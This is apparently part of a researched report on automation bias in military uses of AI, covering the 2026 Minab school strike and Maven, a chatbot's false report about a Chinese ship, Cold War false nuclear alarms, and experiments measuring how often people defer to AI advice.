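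Outsiders can confirm little. Gospel exists, since the Israeli military has described it publicly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that AI had produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021. Harding reports that an investigation by The National found several cases in which Israel mistakenly hit Palestinians who had no connection to Hamas. An error by the AI could explain such cases, but so could a wrong address or a loose rule about who counts as a target. The 10% figure comes from anonymous officers describing an internal sample that the army has never released, but it has spread so widely that Nilza Amaral, of the think tank Chatham House, told Harding "we do know" it. Testing the "rubber stamp" claim properly would require logs of how long each approval took and how often officers said no.

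### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on Saturday 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek). The buildings hit included the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iranian authorities said the first strikes in the area came at about 10:45 a.m. The school was full of children because the Iranian school week starts on Saturday. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images showing at least six precise strikes inside the base and another on the school.

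A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian casualties, identified victims by name and also counted at least 157 dead, with at least 95 others reported wounded. O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The Airwars figure is probably the safest minimum, because it is based on named victims and matches the UN mission's separate count.

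The school building had once been part of the naval base. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall appearing between the two between 2013 and 2016. By 2016 the school also had its own entrance, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to Newswav. The Associated Press concluded that the school had features visible from the air that could have identified it as civilian, according to KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. Recent images would therefore have shown for about a decade that the site had changed.

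Central Command used outdated information from the Pentagon to set the coordinates for the strike, CNN reported. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of potential targets around the world, and a former senior defence official explains in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* how an entry can become outdated. Specialist analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight, but the entry may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. An entry can therefore still seem reliable because of the original checks, long after the facts have changed.

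### Which warnings did people miss?

Investigators found that at least one analyst had noticed changes at the Minab site years earlier and written a note, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The people who prepared the strike missed the note, partly because the military's systems did not share information.

CNN's sources describe a more deliberate failure. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (July 2026), Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. According to Common Dreams' summary of an earlier CNN report, the warnings told senior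 officials that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". One source said the military knew within days what had gone wrong, because the target came from "obviously old info".

Both accounts can be true, since the note concerned one site and the warnings concerned the age of the data in general. Only the account of bypassed warnings implies that a commander had a chance to stop, because someone who never received the note could not have decided to ignore it.

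If CNN's account is right, Minab is also hard to treat as a simple case of automation bias, because the computer system raised an alert and people overrode it. They seem to have acted more like the Therac-25 operators, who pressed a key to get past an error message, than like Skitka's students, who obeyed their aid. The warnings may also have been too common to be useful. If a large share of the Iranian entries were years old, so many would have carried an age warning that the one for the school would not have stood out. No public account gives the number of warnings, so this is a guess, but it would help explain why officers treated them as an obstacle.

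People usually explain the lack of checking by the pace of the campaign. A thousand targets in the first 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. By day 11 the United States had carried out about 5,500 strikes, according to Harding, and O'Connor puts the number of targets at 13,000 after a month. At that scale even a very accurate list produces disasters. If 1% of the entries had been out of date, ten targets would have been wrong on the first day and 130 over the first month.

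But the figure of 86 seconds is a misleading measure of the time available for review, because many teams work in parallel and planners can check a fixed site long before the aircraft take off. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a recent satellite image of a site with its database entry, 25 analysts could check a thousand sites in two and a half eight-hour shifts each. The real workload may well have been bigger, since planners consider more sites than they strike, and CNN's sources also described staff shortages, according to *CNN* (Σγούρδου, 2026), an article on the Greek edition of HuffPost. Still, the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, but no comparable threat forced planners to approve the Minab target before somebody had looked at a new image.

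### What part did Maven play?

Bloomberg's investigation in the autumn of 2026, which EconoTimes summarises, makes the most direct case that military personnel relied too much on AI. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

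The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that other officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common kind of human mistake in war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also attributes the strike to human error. It adds that although public information and satellite images showed a school, a reviewer working only from the outdated file would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison of old and new images.

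Outdated data can lead to deadly errors even without AI. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had the wrong address for the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such mistakes still showed the embassy at its former site. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He added that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies how armed forces already work.

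Blaming AI and blaming people partly overlap, because automation bias is itself a human error. The school might have stayed on the list even if people had prepared the list without Maven, since the stale entry would still have existed. But planners could have prepared far fewer targets in a day, so they might not have got to the school, or might have looked harder at it. Maven also made the entry look more authoritative. An officer who saw the school among Maven's recommendations could easily have assumed that the recommendation reflected the latest evidence, when the system may only have passed on an old label. The matching radar reports in the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown may have created false confidence in a similar way.

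To show automation bias in the strict sense, the inquiry would have to establish that reviewers had information that contradicted Maven and followed Maven anyway. The bypassed warnings come close, but they indicated only that the data was old and did not mention a school. People involved in the review made the judgment of "too much confidence" after the event, when the outcome was known. Their involvement gives the judgment weight, though some of them may have had reasons to blame the software rather than commanders.

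There is less reason to think that the model itself was wrong. Nobody has reported that Maven misread an image of the school, and according to published accounts, the software correctly matched the site to a record that was wrong. Maven's image recognition does make many mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, though those figures describe an older version.

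Reports conflict about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was also part of the system. The Decoder writes that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told the New York Times that it does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, warned Harding that language models sometimes swap digits or invent facts that a later tool may repeat. Such errors are a real danger, but the old database entry is enough to explain the Minab strike.

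*Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues that planners can choose which datasets such platforms draw on, and that the platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. If planners fed the system outdated information, it argues, they had configured it badly and the error was preventable. Keating notes that Palantir has since changed Maven to re-check its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. But CNN's reporting suggests a limit to the institute's argument, because commanders went ahead despite existing warnings about old data.

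### The missing specialists

During 2025, the Pentagon cut most of the staff who worked to reduce harm to civilians, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which draws on reporting by The Intercept. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine, and Central Command's own team from ten to one. The Pentagon also stopped developing a database that would have helped it track incidents in which American forces harmed civilians.

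Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike, and linked this to the staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. A former Pentagon official quoted by KTNV went further, calling the strike a natural result of the cuts and of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality".

That is hard to prove, because the larger team might have missed the school too. Ten people would have had 100 targets each on the first day's list. But they could have concentrated on sites near homes, clinics and schools, and the Minab school was within 100 yards of the base. One person could not have done even that for a thousand targets. The cuts matter to the question of overreliance because a targeting officer checks whether a site is a valid target, which the database already lists it as, while a specialist in civilian harm starts by asking who else uses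 the site. That question is a reason to look for a newer image, which would give the review information it otherwise lacks, independent of the database.

Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that would help prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. Software could in principle do part of the specialists' job, such as flagging every proposed target near a playground. The Pentagon removed most of the specialists, and as far as is publicly known, it had no such tool ready on the first day of the war.

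### The case that people remain in charge

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, defended the use of AI on 11 March. Harding quotes him as saying that it does in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that "the final decision is always made by a human". David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, though this was his own assessment and not a finding of the inquiry. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

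A good argument for automated sorting is that modern sensors collect more than any staff could read, so without it, most of the material would often go unread. Software that takes over routine searching could also give analysts more time to check doubtful sites. Noah Sylvia, of the British defence think tank RUSI, told Harding that failing to update the intelligence was ultimately a human error, even if AI played a role. He also expected American reviewers to spend longer on a target than the 20 seconds reported in Gaza. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether AI has made American strikes more or less accurate overall. One terrible error among thousands of strikes is not enough to tell, particularly when the public does not know how many others there were. The Associated Press found that other targets hit on the same day also had visibly civilian features.

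Cooper's assurance establishes who had the authority to decide, but it doesn't address the critics' question of what that person knew and how long they spent. Lavender's reviewers also made the final decisions. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time available to review each package of intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He thinks leaders have confused the number of targets struck with progress towards winning. If so, they will tend to use the time the software saves to produce more targets, and give little of it to the reviewers. The 13,000 targets of the first month suggest that this happened.

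### An inquiry without a published result

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment had pointed to American responsibility, according to Cohen. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation would interview everyone from the planners to those who fired. The officer in charge, a general from outside Central Command, submitted an initial report in April, and Central Command has held it since. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November, but O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released the findings as of 26 November.

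The UN mission has concluded that there are reasonable grounds to believe the strike was the war crime of deliberately directing an attack at a civilian object. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), written when the first findings leaked in March, treated the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Facts that only the Pentagon has could change either judgment. The public does not know who approved the target, whether that person saw the warnings, how long the review lasted or what Maven displayed beside the school's entry.

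The military also skipped a step that might have provided some answers. The DIA normally carries out a third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant images and other intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered it, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. One American official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay since April reflected failures going back years. Another source said both could have been done at the same time.

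One of Cohen's sources also gave a less innocent motive, saying that senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The assessment angered Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job.

Whatever the reason, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews from the investigation while its commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. The restriction denied other officers feedback that might have corrected any excess trust in Maven. Those still working through Maven's recommendations that summer had read about Minab in the news, but most could not find out what their colleagues had seen on the screen.

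## Has a machine's false report ever brought states close to war?

Nobody corrected the old record behind the Minab strike until after the missiles had landed. On several other occasions, officials found a computer's error in time, but only after forces had begun preparing to act against another nuclear power. The latest known case, in the spring of 2026, involved a chatbot, and the older ones involved missile-warning systems during the Cold War. The alarms were clearly false, but it is much less clear how close any of them came to starting a war.

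### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

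Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

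The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A commander might ask what a chatbot's answer is based on, but in the usual format the same claim looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) makes a similar point about the format. American intelligence standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and say how uncertain they are, but nobody has reported whether this document included either.

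Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That probably fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, though the public does not know whether the manifest contradicted the answer. It fits the commanders less well, because they apparently did not know that a machine had identified the cargo and believed what looked like a colleague's report. A course on the dangers of trusting AI would not have helped them much, since they had no reason to think they were trusting one, but a line in the report disclosing the chatbot's role might have helped.

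The claim should also have seemed unlikely because ships rarely carry nuclear components. Suppose that one ship in 100,000 carries them, and that a chatbot wrongly reports them on one ship in 1,000. About 99% of its reports would then be false. The analyst may have had other grounds to suspect this ship, which would make the claim more likely to be true, but CNN's sources did not mention any.

Keating points out that CNN's report does not explain how officials discovered the error. If they found it through a compulsory check of the evidence before any boarding, the same procedure might catch the next mistake, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next mistake might go unnoticed. The circumstances were also fairly favourable. A cargo ship is slow, so there was time to ask questions, and boarding a Chinese vessel is unusual enough to attract senior attention. The Minab school, by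 contrast, was one of about a thousand targets in a single day.

### How much of the story is confirmed?

All the published accounts go back to CNN's anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages from CNN's account that give the number of sources for each claim. Four described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

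Other outlets repeat that AI formatted the report, but they took this from CNN, so they don't independently confirm it. Some details have also changed in the retelling. For example, Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, attributes the remark about starting a war to CNN's "sources", in the plural. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

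No government has confirmed or denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP, the news agency whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Feng's article, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese academics but no officials. One academic, Shen Yi of Fudan University, said AI becomes risky when speed comes before verification.

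The core of the account is credible because four people described the planned interception and the Pentagon did not deny it when CNN asked for comment. The claim about war is much weaker. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, a more cautious and probably better judgment.

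In a precedent that did not involve AI, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran in 1993. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found no such chemicals. Beijing was furious, but the false report ended in embarrassment rather than fighting. An armed boarding without China's consent in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, particularly if the crew had resisted.

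It also supports a point that Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made to Keating. There have always been bad intelligence officers who don't ask where their information comes from, but Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before. Schuler reports that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

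### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian organisation, watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed a large incoming Soviet nuclear strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon, its backup command post and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would have directed a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

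The four command centres agreed because they were all receiving data from the same computers. The General Accounting Office (1981), Congress's auditor, explained in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that test data had got into the live warning system. The attack on the screens looked realistic because the test data was designed to look that way.

Independent evidence was available within minutes. American satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars on the coasts pick up missiles as they approach. NORAD's officers checked with the stations that operated these sensors, and none had detected any missiles. The check worked because the test data had entered the system downstream of the sensors and so had not affected them. The Air Force later built a separate testing centre to keep simulated attacks off the live computers.

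Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 220. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in Hawaii. This time the Pentagon's figures differed from Strategic Air Command's, and NORAD's screens showed no attack. Duty officers again consulted the sensor stations, which had detected no launches. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

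Engineers traced the false report to a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD's computer constantly sent messages to the other command centres to test the lines, with zeros in the space for the number of missiles. The failing chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two. The system was not designed to check that the message leaving NORAD matched the one its computer had generated.

In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, describes one of these alarms. A military aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. The aide called back to correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to ring the president when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blames the exercise tape of 1979, but that alarm came during working hours in Washington. The hour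 of the call and the twos in the missile counts fit the faulty chip of 1980 better.

The officers had learned from frequent false alarms to doubt their screens. In a Senate report, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 3,703 routine alarms between January 1979 and June 1980, almost seven a day, as well as 147 that staff had to evaluate as possible threats. None was an attack. This experience made it natural to look for a second source, but it could also have made officers slow to believe a real warning. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on the Soviet Union, worried about this after the 1979 alarm and wrote in a memo, now declassified, "There is a complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

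### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Keating writes that Petrov chose not to alert them, but by Petrov's own account, he telephoned to say it was a false alarm.

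Staff watching the satellite's images could not see a missile, but the images came from the same system that had raised the alarm. Ground radars could provide independent evidence only when missiles came over the horizon, some minutes later. Petrov judged the alarm false before then. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and as an engineer he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. He later put his confidence at about 50–50. The radars detected nothing, and investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flame of a rocket.

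Petrov's reasoning depended partly on luck, because the false report showed only five missiles. If he had seen the apparent full-scale attack that NORAD's screens showed in 1979, the same reasoning would have suggested that it was real. He would then have had to wait for the radars with the apparent strike minutes away. Researchers have since turned his dilemma into an experiment.

The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is hard to assess. It rests heavily on interviews that he and a former commander gave after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Soviet records that would test it are not public. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems. That may have been the formal procedure, but leaders would have had only a few minutes to insist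 on it, a few weeks after Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Petrov also thought that his colleagues, whose training was purely military, would have reported an attack if they had been on duty.

### RYAN

Petrov's superiors also had a much slower warning system. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the Soviet security service, the KGB, announced an intelligence programme called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". It was meant to detect Western preparations for a surprise first strike early enough to respond.

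One part of the effort was a computer model. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, gave the best public description of it in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report declassified in 2015. According to the report, the model weighed about 40,000 military, political and economic factors and expressed Soviet power as a single number, with American power fixed at 100. KGB specialists believed the Soviet Union was safe at 60, would ideally be at 70, and would be dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

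The number measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack itself. The KGB assumed that a sufficiently superior United States might be tempted to strike first. That assumption seems to have been wrong, and if so, more accurate data about factories and warheads would have made the score more precise without making it a better warning. The KGB could not easily discover the error, because a year without a nuclear attack is consistent both with an enemy who never intended one and with an enemy who is still preparing.

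KGB officers abroad gathered another kind of evidence. In February 1983, a directive told the London station to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government buildings and changes in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, brought the directive out and later published it with the historian Christopher Andrew. By 1984, the KGB had a list of 292 indicators, according to East German secret police files.

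Gordievsky said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as grounds for concern and asked for more, so Moscow and its officers could each take the other's behaviour as confirmation. The error resembles automation bias because people followed a system despite their doubts, but fear of superiors probably explains it better than faith in a computer.

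In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". It credited the American response partly to luck. Leonard Perroots, the general in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level. The board found that he had acted on instinct, without knowing how frightened the Soviets might be.

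Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Nate Jones, who pressed for the release of the advisory board's report, argues in *Able Archer 83* (2016) that the danger was real. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Simon Miles, 2020) uses Eastern European archives to argue that RYAN was still rudimentary in 1983 and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, found no sign of alarm about the exercise in the Politburo records he examined. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 also concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, but the advisory board later criticised that conclusion as overconfident.

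On the narrower question of the computer's role, the sceptics have the stronger case for now. No published document shows a Soviet leader making a decision because of the score, and the description of the model comes from American intelligence rather than KGB files. The alert in East Germany and Poland is better documented, but commanders could have ordered it as a precaution against an exercise that looked like preparation for war. The Kremlin also had independent evidence. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had told his handlers that NATO was not preparing to attack. RYAN is therefore good evidence that a state can build an elaborate system around a mistaken view of its enemy, but it only weakly supports the claim that such a system nearly caused a war.

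### When nobody catches the error

In August 1964, a false alarm helped to start a war. On the night of the 4th, the crews of two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported, based on radar and sonar contacts in bad weather, that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. Within hours John Herrick, the commander on the scene, cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the contacts, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that day. Three days later Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia.

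Officials in Washington had looked for independent evidence and believed they had found it in intercepted North Vietnamese messages. In a study that the National Security Agency released in 2005, agency historian Robert Hanyok examined its files and concluded that there had been no attack on 4 August. He found that officials had misread some messages, including ones about a real clash two days earlier, and had left out most of the intercepts that suggested no attack had taken place. Human error mattered at least as much here as anything on the screens, and Johnson's administration already had reasons to want to act.

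Having a second source was therefore not enough. In 1979 and 1980, NORAD officers consulted sensor stations that could contradict their screens, and they accepted the stations' answer. In 1964, officials selected the intercepts that supported the first report. The Patriot batteries that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 may also have lacked an independent check, because the radars that agreed about a missile may have been interfering with one another. Johnson could have taken days to find the truth but did not, whereas NORAD's officers found it in minutes. Their advantage was a routine for asking the sensor stations, which they had used hundreds of times on false alarms.

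These comparisons rest on a few cases that do not represent all false reports. Journalists hear about errors that somebody caught at a dramatic moment. An analyst who notices a chatbot's mistake and deletes it makes no news, so the public record omits many successes of human review. It also omits failures that nobody ever recognised. If officials caught 50 of 100 false reports and never discovered that the others were wrong, every error they knew of would be one they had caught, just as if they had caught all 100.

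False nuclear alarms are a partial exception, because everyone would know if one had led to a nuclear war. Even so, three alarms without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how the next one would end. If each had carried a 50% chance of disaster, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance of avoiding disaster all three times. The real risk was probably far lower, since launching a nuclear attack would have required many more people to make mistakes, but reaching that conclusion requires knowing how the systems worked as well as how the alarms ended.

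Less serious errors may never be discovered. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, they would have seen that the report was wrong, but an air strike might have sunk the cargo and, with it, the evidence of the error.

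## How often do people defer to AI in national security experiments?

Unlike accidents and near misses, experiments can show how often people defer to machines, because the experimenters decide when the machine is wrong. Their results vary widely. West Point cadets identifying aircraft followed an AI's wrong advice about 8% of the time. Online volunteers in a simulated drone war reversed their decisions about two-thirds of the time when a robot contradicted them at random. Researchers found algorithm aversion instead among 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a copy of a real targeting system. Much of the variation probably comes from differences between the tasks, particularly whether people could check the advice.

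### The aircraft test

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the broadest of these experiments and published it in International Studies Quarterly in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each person used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants practised on five clear images without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds per image and some features were partly or completely hidden.

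After giving a first answer, participants in eight of the nine conditions received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could then keep or change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

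Horowitz and Kahn measured deference by how often people switched their answer. Since everyone had already answered alone, a switch suggests that the advice changed their mind. But the experiment can't show how many people would have switched without advice, because those in the ninth condition had no chance to switch. A switch also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time.

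People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure understates how often they deferred, because much of the advice matched their first answer. When there are two possible answers and the advice is right or wrong at random, it contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, regardless of skill. If almost all the switches happened in those rounds, people switched in roughly 46% of disagreements.

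Participants switched their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. After AI advice, they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch on the harder images, but only 1.7 points more likely to switch if the AI was described as well tested. People who had got every practice image wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

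### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that deference would first rise and then fall with knowledge of AI. They drew on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot recognise both its uses and its limits. To test it, Horowitz and Kahn combined three scores into an index of AI background: familiarity (such as having read about AI in the news), experience (such as programming or using AI applications), and knowledge, from a two-question quiz. They then estimated how likely people were to switch after AI advice:

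| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the differences are fairly small, and the evidence for the fall at the top of the combined index is weaker than it looks. The 16% figure seems to be an extrapolation, because the study's coefficients produce it only for a perfect score of 1, and the highest score in its summary statistics is 0.86. At 0.86, the same coefficients give about 19%, close to the 20% for people with no AI background. Few respondents scored near the top. The average score was 0.23, and only 25 of 9,016 respondents got both quiz questions fully right.

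The curve alone also can't show who relied on AI too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe the people with the least AI background as slightly averse and those in the middle as prone to automation bias, but these labels compare the groups with each other, not with a correct rate of switching. The results for people who did badly during practice are better evidence that expertise helps. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Those with more background seem to have been better at choosing when to switch.

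### The West Point cadets

Soldiers might defer to AI more than civilians do because combat rewards speed, or they might defer less because they train for decisions with serious consequences. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

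The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the young civilians 18.2%. Across all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% (20 of 516) and the young civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). Both measures include rounds in which the wrong advice matched a person's wrong first answer and so could not mislead them. The cadets were better at the task and probably had fewer such rounds, so excluding these rounds would, if anything, widen the gap.

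The cadets also switched almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in training, while the civilians made practically no distinction. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of better calibrated trust, and it is sensible for someone who has only a description to go on. But in this experiment, chance decided whether the advice was right, regardless of the description. If such descriptions are wrong, people who rely on them will misjudge how far to trust the system, which was part of the problem with Patriot.

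The study found no difference between cadets and civilians in accepting good advice, with algorithm aversion at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians. These figures are probably misleading, because they seem to count every round in which the AI was right and the person did not switch, even if the person's first answer was already right. About half the advice was right, so 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with good advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice images right, so they probably had nothing to correct in most of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. It is therefore unclear whether the cadets made good use of good advice.

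It is also unclear why the cadets resisted bad advice better than the civilians did. Familiarity with AI, at least as the study measured it, doesn't explain the gap, even though West Point teaches every cadet about AI and the cadets' average score on the quiz was nearly twice the civilians'. In a statistical model that included AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, none of these made a significant difference, and the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower.

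Selection might explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. West Point chooses its students, and only 45% of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for very little course credit. The cadets were also much better than the civilians at recognising the aircraft in practice (77% against 52%), and people who are sure of an answer have less reason to change it. The model adjusts for practice scores, but these are a rough measure of skill because they come from only five images. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, when chatbots were much less familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the date matters little, because recognising aircraft takes no knowledge of AI.

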